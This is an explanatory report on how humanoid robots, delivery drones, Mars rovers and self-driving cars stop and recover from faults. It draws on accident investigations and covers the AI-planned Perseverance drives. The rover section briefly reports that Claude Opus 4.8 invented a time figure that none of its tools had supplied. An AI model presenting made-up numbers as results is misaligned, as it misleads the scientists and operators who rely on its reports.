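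Wheeled mobile robots usually protect people by keeping their distance and stopping when someone gets too close. Melonee Wise of Agility told Tech Briefs that this is harder for a humanoid, partly because it has to balance actively and its work involves touching things.

Agility announced the Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. It is designed to lift 50 pounds (23 kg), up from 35. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Agility's announcement, according to which the robot continuously monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In the promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

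While the robot is walking out of the way or standing still, it has to keep balancing, so it falls if the power fails. Once seated, it does not have far to fall. If it can hold that pose without its motors, it has reached a safe state in the full sense, and someone can switch it off.

A humanoid needs time to stop and sit down. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes the robot stopping and sitting but gives no trigger distances, no time for sitting down and no fallback for a robot that can't sit. A rough calculation shows why those figures matter. Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to detect a person, 0.6 seconds to finish its step and stand still, and another 1.5 seconds to sit, and that it moves half a metre before it stands still.

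| Response | Time | Person walks at 1.6 m/s | Robot moves | Reach if it falls | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and stand | 0.9 s | 1.4 m | 0.5 m | 1.7 m | 3.6 m |
| Stop, then sit | 2.4 s | 3.8 m | 0.5 m | 1.7 m | 6.0 m |

These figures are illustrative, and they include the robot's full height because it could fall at any point before it is seated. A person who comes round a corner two metres away reaches the robot in 1.25 seconds, even if the robot isn't moving. By then the robot may have had time to stop, but not to sit down. Starting to sit may still help, because a robot halfway down has less far to fall, provided that bending its knees doesn't make it less stable.

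A humanoid also won't always be able to sit down. It may be holding a full bin, or there may be a pallet behind it or a person crouching at its feet. Putting the bin down first takes more time. Standing still with an alarm on may be the best response left, but the robot then depends on its motors to stay upright until the person leaves. A buyer would need to know which of these the robot does and who is allowed to let it stand up again.

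Agility also plans protection from outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a partnership with FORT Robotics that gives a supervisor a portable stop device and can extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors. A sensor on the far side of a corner could provide the missing seconds. The portable device, too, has to trigger the controlled stop, because a walking robot would fall if the supervisor cut its power.

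The evidence for these features varies a good deal:

| Feature | What is known | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled stop | A category 1 stop on earlier Digits | A listed feature of an existing product |
| Safety controller | A controller for level d functions on earlier Digits; "software-based" safety control on Digit 5 | A listed feature for the earlier robot, a company statement for the new one |
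| Detecting people | AI software and cameras, running on an NVIDIA computer | A stated design, with outside certification to follow |
| Avoiding, stopping or sitting | The announcement and a promotional video | Advertised |
| Working without barriers | The design goal; deliveries are due in 2027 | Advertised |

Detecting people is the hardest of these to prove, because Digit 5 relies on AI for it instead of a scanner with a known failure rate. NVIDIA says it and Agility will use an inspection laboratory to check the software, AI components and cybersecurity against several standards before final third-party certification. One of the documents, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is about AI in safety functions.

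Agility's operating record can't settle the matter either. Its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about safety when people walk past. Even if a safety function had run for 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that its dangerous failure rate was below about 46 per million hours. Level d requires fewer than one per million hours. Showing that by experience alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is why certifiers also examine the design.

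### The standard for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 is a planned safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. It covers a robot that balances on two wheels but not a household humanoid. Agility helped propose the standard. According to Automation World, the company prefers the term "dynamically stable" because "humanoid" is vague.

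Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an article by Novanta, a supplier in the working group. By mid-2026 the text was a committee draft. It still has to go through comment and voting across ISO, then final approval. On this timeline, it would be published in mid-2028, after the first Digit 5 deliveries.

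Novanta asks how to design safety systems for machines that can lose their stability. No earlier standard covers such humanoids. Novanta also describes a tension between making requirements clear enough to ensure safety and keeping them flexible enough for AI-driven control to keep developing.

A rule that the motors must be off within half a second would make walking robots fall. A robot lying on the floor might satisfy a rule that it must reach "a stable condition", much as a stop in a traffic lane might count as a minimal risk condition for a car. A workable rule would probably have to state how far the robot may move, how long it may take and which positions count as stable, and deal separately with failures that make a fall unavoidable. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* similarly describes the engineer's task, from a vendor's perspective, as managing the robot's momentum, including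 its orientation and how quickly it slows, instead of just stopping the motors.

### Two drones that stopped their motors in the air

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises like an aeroplane and drops its package from about 13 feet (4 metres). It flies and lands without a pilot at the controls. After landing, its software should stop the propellers, because spinning blades are dangerous to anyone who approaches, but the same command in flight destroys the drone.

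On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 drone was returning to its landing pad at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, when it cut the power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) and fell. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025, reprinted from Bloomberg) reports that faulty readings from the lidar, which measures the distance to the ground, made the software register both drones as landed. Nobody was hurt.

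The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", followed by a loss of engine power in flight. The wording comes from RecallCheck's copy of the agency's record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

The sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. DroneDJ (2025) gives the same explanation but relies on Bloomberg's article, so it adds no independent support. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The answer matters for fixing the sensor, since engineers can test for rain. Whatever caused the false altitude reading, the software then treated a drone more than 50 metres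 up as if it were on the ground.

The December crashes were four minutes apart, and the first did not prevent the second. In October 2025, two MK30s also hit the same crane in Arizona, the second while the crane's operator was investigating the first impact. These cases suggest that the unexplained loss of one drone should trigger a response in others that run the same software or fly the same route. However, ordering every drone to land immediately in December could have caused more crashes, because the fault was in how the software recognised a landing. Hovering while someone looked at the data would have been safer for as long as the batteries lasted.

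### Whether the old landing switches would have helped

The previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs that the ground pushes in when the drone touches down. Its software registered a landing if two of the three sensors indicated one, according to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, but one source pointed out that the MK27 was designed to be able to land in customers' gardens, a goal Amazon had since backed away from.

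Amazon called the reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors and met the aviation regulator's requirements.

An earlier accident partly supports Amazon's argument. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes the June 2019 crash of an uncrewed prototype air taxi from Aurora Flight Sciences. The aircraft had squat switches, and its software entered "ground" mode either when they closed or when it detected the jolt of a landing. During a flight test, the airframe began to vibrate strongly. The software misclassified the vibration as a landing jolt and set the eight lift motors to idle, and the aircraft fell onto the runway. It also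 had a radar altimeter that could have shown it was still in the air, but the landing logic didn't use it in that test configuration.

So the rule that combines the sensors matters as much as the sensors themselves:

| Rule for "landed" | One sensor wrongly reports the ground | One sensor misses the ground | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor decides | Motors stop in flight | Propellers keep turning after landing | MK30 in December 2024, as Bloomberg's account implies |
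| Either of two signals is enough | Motors stop in flight | Motors stop as intended | Aurora, 2019 |
| Two of three must agree | No effect | Motors stop as intended | MK27 |
| All must agree | No effect | Propellers keep turning after landing | A stricter alternative |

Suppose each sensor has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly reporting the ground during a flight, and the errors are independent. With one sensor, the motors stop in the air about once in a thousand flights. If either of two sensors can stop them, this happens about once in 500 flights. If two of three must agree, it happens about three times in a million. Amazon's old rule would probably have kept both drones in the air in December, if the source described it accurately, because the switches would not have closed at 66 metres. This doesn't make the MK27 safer overall, since other parts can also fail.

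That calculation depends mainly on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Dust or rain that causes one lidar to give a wrong reading will probably do the same to a second one beside it, but wouldn't affect a metal switch. Amazon says it now uses multiple sensor inputs to prevent accidents from a single wrong lidar reading, and the regulator approved its changes on 12 March 2025. Kudrna declined to describe how the systems work, so outsiders can't judge whether the new inputs could all fail for the same reason.

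### When the recovery itself causes the crash

Aurora's test team had already decided to end the flight when the motors went to idle. The engineers had noticed brief gaps in the data and abnormal motor speeds, and the pilot selected the automatic landing. The abort was sensible, but it activated the faulty part of the software. Engineers had set the jolt threshold from earlier vibration measurements, and the vibration on this flight was stronger. A recovery function is likely to run when the aircraft is already behaving abnormally, so thresholds taken from normal flights may be too low for it.

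The MK30 has its own recovery function, which Amazon calls safe contingent landing. When the drone meets an obstacle, other air traffic, unexpected weather or, in rare cases, several system failures, it switches to vertical flight and looks for a clear place to land. FLYING reports that in November 2025 an MK30 clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery in Waco, Texas, and used the function to land, with damaged propellers and no reported injuries.

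NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes an earlier test of the same function, in February 2025, that ended in a crash. Amazon's staff had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area. While the MK30 hovered above it, an employee flew another drone overhead. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

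The NTSB attributed the accident to the failure to keep clear of the cart. The NTSB gives no separate reason for the climb, so this crash is weaker evidence of a misjudged mode than the December ones. The crash does show two recovery needs in conflict, because the drone above made a descent necessary while the cart below made it dangerous. Moving sideways might have avoided both hazards.

Returning control to the pilot after an automatic recovery can also be dangerous. The U.S. Air Force investigated the loss of an MQ-9, a large remotely piloted aircraft whose control link failed during a landing attempt. Its software correctly applied full power, and the aircraft took off again. Six seconds later the link returned, and control passed automatically to the pilot, whose throttle lever was still at ground idle. The engine dropped to idle, and the aircraft stalled four seconds later. The pilot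 pushed the lever forward 17 seconds after lift-off but also pulled the nose up steeply, which made the stall worse.

Idle had been a reasonable lever setting while the aircraft was on the runway. The software responded correctly when the link was lost, but it ended that response as soon as the link returned, without checking that the lever matched the power the aircraft needed. A better release condition would have kept the automatic setting until the pilot had moved the lever to match it.

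### How PX4 ranks its responses

PX4, an open-source autopilot that many drone makers use, has a published scheme for what an aircraft does when something fails. Its user guide covers such triggers as a lost radio link, a low battery and a breach of the permitted flight area. The operator chooses a response to most of them, and the main ones form a ladder:

| Response | What the drone does | What it needs |
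|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stays where it is; a multicopter hovers | A position estimate, working motors and battery power |
| Return | Flies to a chosen landing place | All of that, plus enough charge and a clear route |
| Land | Descends where it is | Working motors and a tolerable surface below |
| Terminate | Ends normal flight control and sets the outputs to preset values, which can release a parachute | Very little, but the drone comes down |

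If two triggers call for different responses, PX4 uses the more severe one. If a response isn't available, it can fall back to the next one, for example by landing where it is when its position estimate is too poor for a return. For most triggers, it first holds for a short, adjustable period so that a pilot has time to notice and take over. It can also respond to several battery thresholds, returning at a critical level and landing immediately at a lower one.

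This is a much more useful specification than "land safely", because an engineer can see which response takes priority and what happens when that response is impossible. Cutting the motors comes last, as a designer of flying machines would want. But a fixed order can't resolve every conflict. In Amazon's February test, holding position would have left the MK30 under the intruder, and landing took it into the cart.

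The ladder would not have helped the drones in December either. A failsafe starts when software detects a problem, but according to Bloomberg, the MK30's software detected a completed landing, so stopping the motors was the normal next step. Everything in the failsafe table depends on PX4's separate landing detector being right. The detector passes through intermediate stages and checks for signs such as low thrust and lack of movement before it declares that a multicopter has landed.

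### Checking the mode before acting on it

In the December crashes, the Aurora accident and the loss of the MQ-9, a command that would have been correct on the ground took effect in the air. More sensors reduce the chance of this error. Carrying out the command gradually also helps, because the machine's movement can reveal the error while there is still time to reverse the command.

When a drone's software detects a landing, it could check the result by reducing thrust by a fifth before it stops the motors. If the drone is on the ground, the ground supports the extra weight and the accelerometer still reads 1 *g*. If the drone is hovering, the reading drops to about 0.8 *g* and the drone accelerates downward at about 2 m/s². After 0.3 seconds it has fallen only 9 cm, and the software can restore the thrust. At 66 metres, that drop would have hardly mattered. The accelerometer reading has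 to be averaged, because strong vibration of the kind that caused the error in Aurora's software could otherwise make this test unreliable too.

A humanoid that sits down before switching off its legs needs a similar check. If the controller registers "seated" while the robot is leaning on a shelf or has one knee on a box, cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person it was sitting down to protect. The robot can instead reduce the force in its legs gradually and restore it if the hips start to sink. This keeps the motors live near a person for longer than switching everything off at once, but for a robot that is already low and still, an extra second or two is probably a smaller risk than a fall.

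## AI-written routes and preset fault limits on Mars rovers

A Mars rover is much easier to stop than a drone or a walking humanoid because it stands on six wheels, moves at a few centimetres per second and stays upright without power. But a radio signal takes 8 to 21 minutes to reach it, so nobody on Earth can call off a drive that is going wrong in time. Engineers therefore set limits beforehand on tilt, wheel slip and other measurements, and onboard software, called fault protection, halts the rover when a measurement crosses one of them.

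### How Claude planned two drives

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. These were the first AI-planned drives on another world, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), a news release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover.

Human planners normally plot a Mars rover's route by studying images of the terrain and setting waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned a route. JPL's engineers first gave it data and experience from years of driving. Claude then examined images from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars, and data on the ground's slope. It identified features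 such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its draft. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates from an earlier Mars mission.

The engineers ran these commands through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. They made only minor changes. The only one that Anthropic or JPL describes was at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, where the engineers split the route more finely than Claude had because images taken from the ground gave them a clearer view. Anthropic says Claude had not seen those images, which is hard to reconcile with JPL's statement that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners.

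Orbital images can't show everything that matters to a rover. In *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, Verma, Maimone and colleagues give the resolution of HiRISE images as 25 cm at best. That is about the clearance the rover needs under its belly, so a rock big enough to scrape it might be only one pixel wide.

AutoNav, the rover's own navigation software, therefore handled the detailed steering, using the rover's cameras to map the ground ahead. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the options AutoNav evaluated on 10 December and the path it chose from one of Claude's waypoints to the next.

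That drive took two and a half hours, at an average of just under 100 metres per hour. With a signal delay of 20 minutes each way, the rover would have driven another 65 metres between a problem occurring and receiving an order to stop, even if someone on Earth had seen the problem and sent the order as soon as the signal arrived.

### Who set the fault limits

No published account identifies who set the fault limits for these two drives. JPL and Anthropic describe the waypoints, the simulation and the human review, but neither mentions the limits. People probably set them or kept the existing values, as the rover teams normally do.

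An AI model that writes a rover's drive commands might also be able to write its fault limits. On NASA's Curiosity rover, planners put some limits into the same command sequence as the drive. If an AI planner filled in both, one misreading of the terrain could produce a bad route and a limit too loose to catch it.

NASA doesn't appear to have announced another AI-planned drive since. In October 2026 Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world, at 45.22 km. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) largely credits AutoNav and describes the waypoints as "selected by rover planners on Earth". In August, Loupia (2026) reported in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes, but didn't name a further drive.

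A more cautious approach keeps the language model out of the planning. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) used a conventional search algorithm to plan routes for a simulated Moon rover. The language model could run that planner with a user's conditions and explain the result, but it couldn't override it.

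Even in this role, a model can invent numbers. When asked how much time a plan left within its 24-hour budget, Claude Opus 4.8 also attributed 1.4 hours of the slack to one segment, a figure none of its tools had supplied. An invented number in an explanation may mislead a scientist, but an invented tilt limit could let a rover continue up a slope that should have stopped it.

### How fault protection halts a drive

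*Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*, by Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, describes the procedure in detail. Curiosity's drive on sol 472 (a sol is a Martian day) is a good example.

Before a drive, the planners simulate it on a three-dimensional model of the terrain. The simulator settles a virtual rover onto the ground along the route and calculates how far it will tilt. For sol 472 the highest predicted tilt was 8 degrees. The limit for the drive was 12 degrees, well below Curiosity's usual maximum of 30.

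During the drive, onboard software compared the measured tilt with the limit eight times a second. The accelerometers that measure tilt are noisy, so one high reading was not enough to stop the rover. When four readings in a row exceeded 12 degrees, with the tilt reaching 12.3, the software halted the drive. At its top speed of 4.2 cm per second, Curiosity travels about 2 cm in the time four readings take.

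Curiosity was in no danger of tipping over at 12.3 degrees, but the tilt was one and a half times what the simulation had predicted, so either the rover had drifted off course or the terrain model was wrong. Either way, the rest of the plan was suspect. A limit set just above the prediction therefore checks the plan as well as protecting against accidents. This should be useful with an AI planner because it can expose a bad route even if nobody foresaw the mistake behind it. For this to work, the prediction has to come from a source other than the planner, such as the simulator.

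After a halt, the software records a goal error, a motion error, or both. A goal error means that the rover didn't reach its destination but is still safe. A motion error means that it crossed a safety threshold and the operations team has to find out why. After either error, later drive commands fail without moving the wheels, so a rover that stops short of the third waypoint can't set off for the fourth.

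The team normally clears errors through the commands it sends for the next drive. It cleared them within one or two sols in 81% of cases, and the longest wait was 12 sols. Errors caused only by a drive running out of time clear automatically, so that the rover can still turn to a good heading for sending its data.

The approach is older than Curiosity. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) describes similar checks on Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004. The rovers' software compared tilt and other measurements with preset limits, mostly eight times a second.

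Wheel slip takes longer to detect. Slip is the share of the wheels' commanded movement that doesn't move the rover, so at 100% slip the wheels spin without moving it at all. Curiosity measures slip by comparing camera images taken before and after a step, typically one metre apart. A faster driving mode checks only every 20 metres, a distance the team chose based on how deeply it was willing to bury the wheels. Opportunity had once dug itself in during about 45 metres of commanded driving and was stuck for five weeks.

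Fault protection doesn't include a rollback. On sol 2086 Curiosity halted on a rocky slope because its wheel slip had reached 64.8%. The team raised the slip limit to 90% and tried again the next sol, but slip reached 98.7% and the rover made no progress. People then had to plan a retreat, and on sol 2089 the rover backed up one metre and took another route. The delay did no reported harm because the rover could sit safely on the slope in the meantime.

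### Stopping at a hazard or steering round it

Tilt and slip limits react to something that is already happening to the rover. Perseverance can also look for hazards ahead, and its planners choose what it does about them. Verma and colleagues give the distance it had driven in each mode by sol 1265, in September 2024:

| Mode | Response to a hazard predicted ahead | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers round it | 22.3 km |
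| Guarded | Stops with a fault | 180 m |
| Unguarded | None; the rover doesn't assess the terrain ahead | 7.3 km |

On a long drive, guarded mode would stop the rover at the first large rock in its way. Curiosity's planners often use the rover's version of this mode for short stretches they can't see well, such as the ground behind a ridge. They may want the rover to continue only if the planned path is safe, and not to choose another path that could damage its wheels. One guarded drive stopped 5.7 cm short of its goal.

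A rover that is free to steer around obstacles first changes its route if it can, and stops if it can't find a safe path.

A rover's freedom to choose its own route can conflict with its preset fault limits. On sol 683, Curiosity's AutoNav turned to avoid an obstacle. The planners had limited how far the rover's heading could change, because an unexpected turn can mean that the wheels on one side are slipping. AutoNav did not have that limit, so its correct manoeuvre triggered a halt. An AI planner that changes its route during a drive would have the same problem unless it received the limits as an input. Human planners can also set limits incorrectly, and a mistake in setting this one stopped Curiosity on sol 1689.

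Perseverance has separate tilt limits for choosing a path and for halting. For its first three years, AutoNav rejected any path with a predicted tilt above 16 degrees. The team raised this limit to 20 degrees in April 2024 and to 24 that August, when the rover began climbing towards the rim of Jezero Crater. Thousands of simulated drives supported the last change. The limit at which fault protection halts the rover stayed at 25 degrees.

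Verma and colleagues say these changes improved performance without increasing the risk to the vehicle, and the unchanged halting limit supports that. However, the margin between the two limits fell from nine degrees to one, so a much smaller error in AutoNav's prediction can now end a drive. After the August change, AutoNav no longer had trouble finding a path, but four of the five drives between sols 1251 and 1264 ended early because the wheels slipped too much.

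### Curiosity's 116 interrupted drives

In its first seven years on Mars, Curiosity attempted 738 drives and completed 622. Fault protection prevented or cut short the other 116 (15.7%). Mobility faults accounted for 63 of these, and system faults unrelated to mobility for 53. Curiosity still covered 91.7% of the distance it attempted.

Rankin and colleagues list the mobility faults, which fall into these groups:

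| Reason for the fault | Drives |
|---|---|
| Suspension angle outside its limits | 13 |
| Too much wheel slip | 11 |
| No safe path, or too close to an obstacle | 8 |
| Motor stalled or drew too much current | 8 |
| Too much tilt or pitch | 5 |
| Cameras could not track the rover's movement | 5 |
| Heading outside its limits | 4 |
| Command took too long | 4 |
| Edge of the permitted area reached | 2 |
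| An earlier drive had failed | 2 |
| Too little progress for the distance commanded | 1 |

The planners had expected 29 of the 116 interruptions, including 26 drives that ran until a set time of day. A planner may set a goal the rover won't reach so that it drives as far as it can before its next radio contact. The other 87 interruptions, about 12% of attempts, were unexpected.

Some checks were also stricter than necessary. Short circuits detected in the rover's power source prevented five drives from starting. On sol 1309 the team changed the response to "ignore" for the driving and steering motors, so these faults no longer blocked drives. Someone had to judge that the short circuits didn't signal a real problem, which is hard to do from a count of faults alone.

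The 91.7% shows that a robot can abort fairly often and still get most of its work done, provided that each abort leaves it able to continue another day. It is a weaker measure of how well the limits were chosen, because an interrupted drive counts the same whether the halt saved the rover from a sand trap or was unnecessary.

Claude's two successful drives are too few to show whether its routes lead to more halts than human ones. If each drive has a 12% chance of an unexpected interruption, based on Curiosity's record, two in a row will finish without one about 78% of the time. Even if the chance were twice as high, both would succeed in 58% of cases. This comparison is rough because Perseverance is a different rover on different ground.

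### The cost of tight limits

Spirit became stuck in soft soil in 2009. On 17 November, after months of preparation, it began its first attempt to drive out and stopped less than a second later. It stopped because its roll was outside the team's limit, which allowed roll and pitch to change by less than one degree, according to *Tilt Parameters End First Extrication Drive for Spirit* (2009), a notice from NASA and JPL.

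A one-degree tilt is a height difference of only 1.7 cm across one metre. A rover digging itself out of sand can easily move that much. The team called the limits "hair triggers" that might stop the rover frequently. It planned to relax them as it gained confidence.

The halt delayed the next drive by at least a day, to 18 November or later. It also gave the team a more accurate measurement of the rover's roll and pitch for planning the next attempt. Spirit never escaped, and it was lost to the Martian winter in 2010. Nothing in the notice suggests that a looser limit would have saved it, but when a rover needs weeks of attempts to get free before winter, many one-second drives could leave it too little time.

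Perseverance had a longer delay in 2024. On sol 1096 it entered rocky terrain where AutoNav often could not find an acceptable path with the cautious settings that had worked for three years. For the next two months the rover drove only as far as its human planners could see. It averaged 43 metres per drive over 35 drives, compared with about 130 metres for AutoNav drives overall. The terrain accounts for part of that difference, since it would have slowed any planner.

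The team then reviewed the settings one by one. It found, for example, that AutoNav required 25 cm of clearance under the rover when 20 cm was enough. The team had deliberately made Spirit's limit tight for one attempt, but no one had questioned AutoNav's margin because it had caused no trouble on easier ground.

Loose limits can also cause problems. On sol 710, in a sandy valley, Curiosity's planners allowed it to continue until slip exceeded 70% on five consecutive steps. It turned its wheels far enough to travel more than 17 metres but moved less than 8. Images taken the next sol showed the wheels about 9 cm deep in the sand. The choice of limit therefore depends on what can happen while the rover keeps going. A false alarm may be the bigger problem on firm, gently sloping ground, but in deep sand each extra metre of wheel spin can make the rover harder to free.

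### The stops that damaged brakes

Halting a rover may lose a day but is usually harmless. An exception appeared on Perseverance after more than 20 km of driving, when its wheels pushed against mostly buried rocks as they turned to steer. When a motor stalls before reaching its commanded position, fault protection rightly stops the movement. But on sols 897, 929, 1047 and 1052, the stop closed a brake while the motor was still turning too fast.

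Engineers call this a hard-brake event. It can damage the brake and motor and produce debris, so JPL allows each of the rover's mobility motors only five over the mission. The right rear steering motor had three within 156 sols. At that rate, it would have used up the other two in roughly another 100 sols. Curiosity had recorded only three such events across all its driving and steering motors in 2,531 sols.

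JPL stopped driving Perseverance after the event on sol 1052 and traced the cause to a change in the electronics. Perseverance has 41 brakes, compared with Curiosity's 54, but only half as many channels to operate them. Its designers therefore had to connect some brakes in pairs, which open and close together. Every driving and steering motor shares a channel with another one. The failure developed as follows:

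1. A wheel jams against a rock while its motor is still pushing, and tension builds up in the mechanism.
2. The software declares a stall. It can't close the brake on the stalled motor yet, because the other motor in the pair is still turning.
3. In the meantime, only dynamic braking holds the stalled motor. This passive method uses the voltage that a turning motor generates to resist its motion, and it is too weak to hold back the tension.
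4. The stalled motor starts to spin backwards as the tension unwinds.
5. The other motor stops, both brakes close, and one of them clamps a motor that is moving too fast.

A separate brake channel would have held the stalled motor immediately. Each motor's stop was reasonable on its own, but the damage occurred because one had to wait for the other.

JPL solved the problem by changing nine software parameters so that a different fault, which detects a high current lasting too long, would normally trigger before the stall fault. The high-current fault uses a controlled ramp-down, comparable to a controlled stop on a factory arm. The software actively controls the motor as it slows, or holds it in place, until the brakes can close. The new settings were in place by sol 1065, and the rover drove again on sol 1066. Since then, the high-current fault has triggered several times in situations that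 would previously have caused a stall and probably a hard-brake event.

The new stop still depended on the brakes closing in time. Data from a controlled stop on sol 1108 showed that the left rear steering motor had turned about another 100 degrees after the software released it. Curiosity's steering motor turns 1,024 times for each turn of the gear output, so this would move the wheel by only a tenth of a degree, too little to notice in a picture of the rover. The engineers then found similar movements in data from six earlier drives.

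The software had been waiting 110 milliseconds for the brakes to close before it released the motor. Tests on a full rover on Earth showed that this was usually long enough for one brake, but in a pair, the electrical effect of one brake engaging could delay the other. Perseverance's brakes also engaged at a lower current than Curiosity's, which made them slower. JPL measured the longest closing times on the test rover and raised the wait to 250 milliseconds on sol 1213, more than 100 sols after the movement that revealed the problem.

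A drive plan can also reduce the number of stalls. The first three steering faults all occurred as the rover moved its wheels into or out of position for turning on the spot, so the team cut back on such turns in that terrain. JPL reported in October 2026 that all of Perseverance's mobility systems were fully operational and that its newest software makes it "steer less and roll more". An AI planner would need the same information about the brakes. Otherwise it might choose the shortest route even if it has many turns among half-buried rocks, and leave fault protection to stop the rover whenever a wheel jams.

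## Three recovery failures in self-driving cars

A Mars rover can stay where it stopped until its team has worked out what went wrong, but a car that stops on a road may have a lorry coming up behind it, an ambulance trying to get past, or a person under its wheels. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car detected an emergency and had no useful response to it. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car had two possible responses to a collision and used the wrong one. In 2025 and 2026, robotaxis from Waymo and Baidu made stops that a city could have tolerated from a single car, but many cars stopped at once.

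### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. A test operator sat in the driver's seat, but the system was driving. The timings in this table come from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

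| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Lidar classifies her as an unknown object or a vehicle, changing several times |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Lidar classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | She is an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round her |
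| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | The system predicts a collision, can no longer steer round her, and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it also discarded the record of where she had been. It kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane, so it detected the danger very late.

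Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called jerk). When the software detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second, a pause Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The engineers included the pause because they were worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no hazard.

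If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after the pause, the car braked. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

When the system couldn't avoid a collision, recovery therefore depended on the operator, but the system didn't alert her when the pause began. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's system did give earlier warnings in less urgent cases, such as when the car was about to leave its mapped area. About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken three seconds to take control after an alert that the system was disengaging.

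The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone. She was looking down from six seconds until about one second before impact, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. They also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators. The company had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, although people who monitor a system that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention. If the system had checked where she was looking, it could have slowed the car before any emergency arose.

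### What earlier braking would have changed

It is tempting to blame the one-second pause for the death, but removing it alone would have done little. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation gives the speed at which it would have reached that point under different braking rules:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before the original impact | Speed at the point of impact |
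|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| No pause, with Uber's original limits | 56 km/h |
| No pause, with braking that builds up four times as fast | 37 km/h |
| As hard as the road surface allowed, after a 0.2-second delay in the brakes | 23 km/h |

The limit on jerk mattered more than the pause because, at 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, more time than it had left.

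The car had a better opportunity to brake 3.8 seconds before impact, when the classification began to alternate and the car was still about 72 metres away. Steady braking at 3 m/s², which is firm but not violent, would have stopped it in 67 metres. The car could therefore slow down for an unidentified object on the road ahead, even if the software doesn't predict a collision. It would slow down unnecessarily more often, but slowing gently for a plastic bag is less of a nuisance than an emergency stop.

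The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. In many of these runs the car didn't need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to get out of its way.

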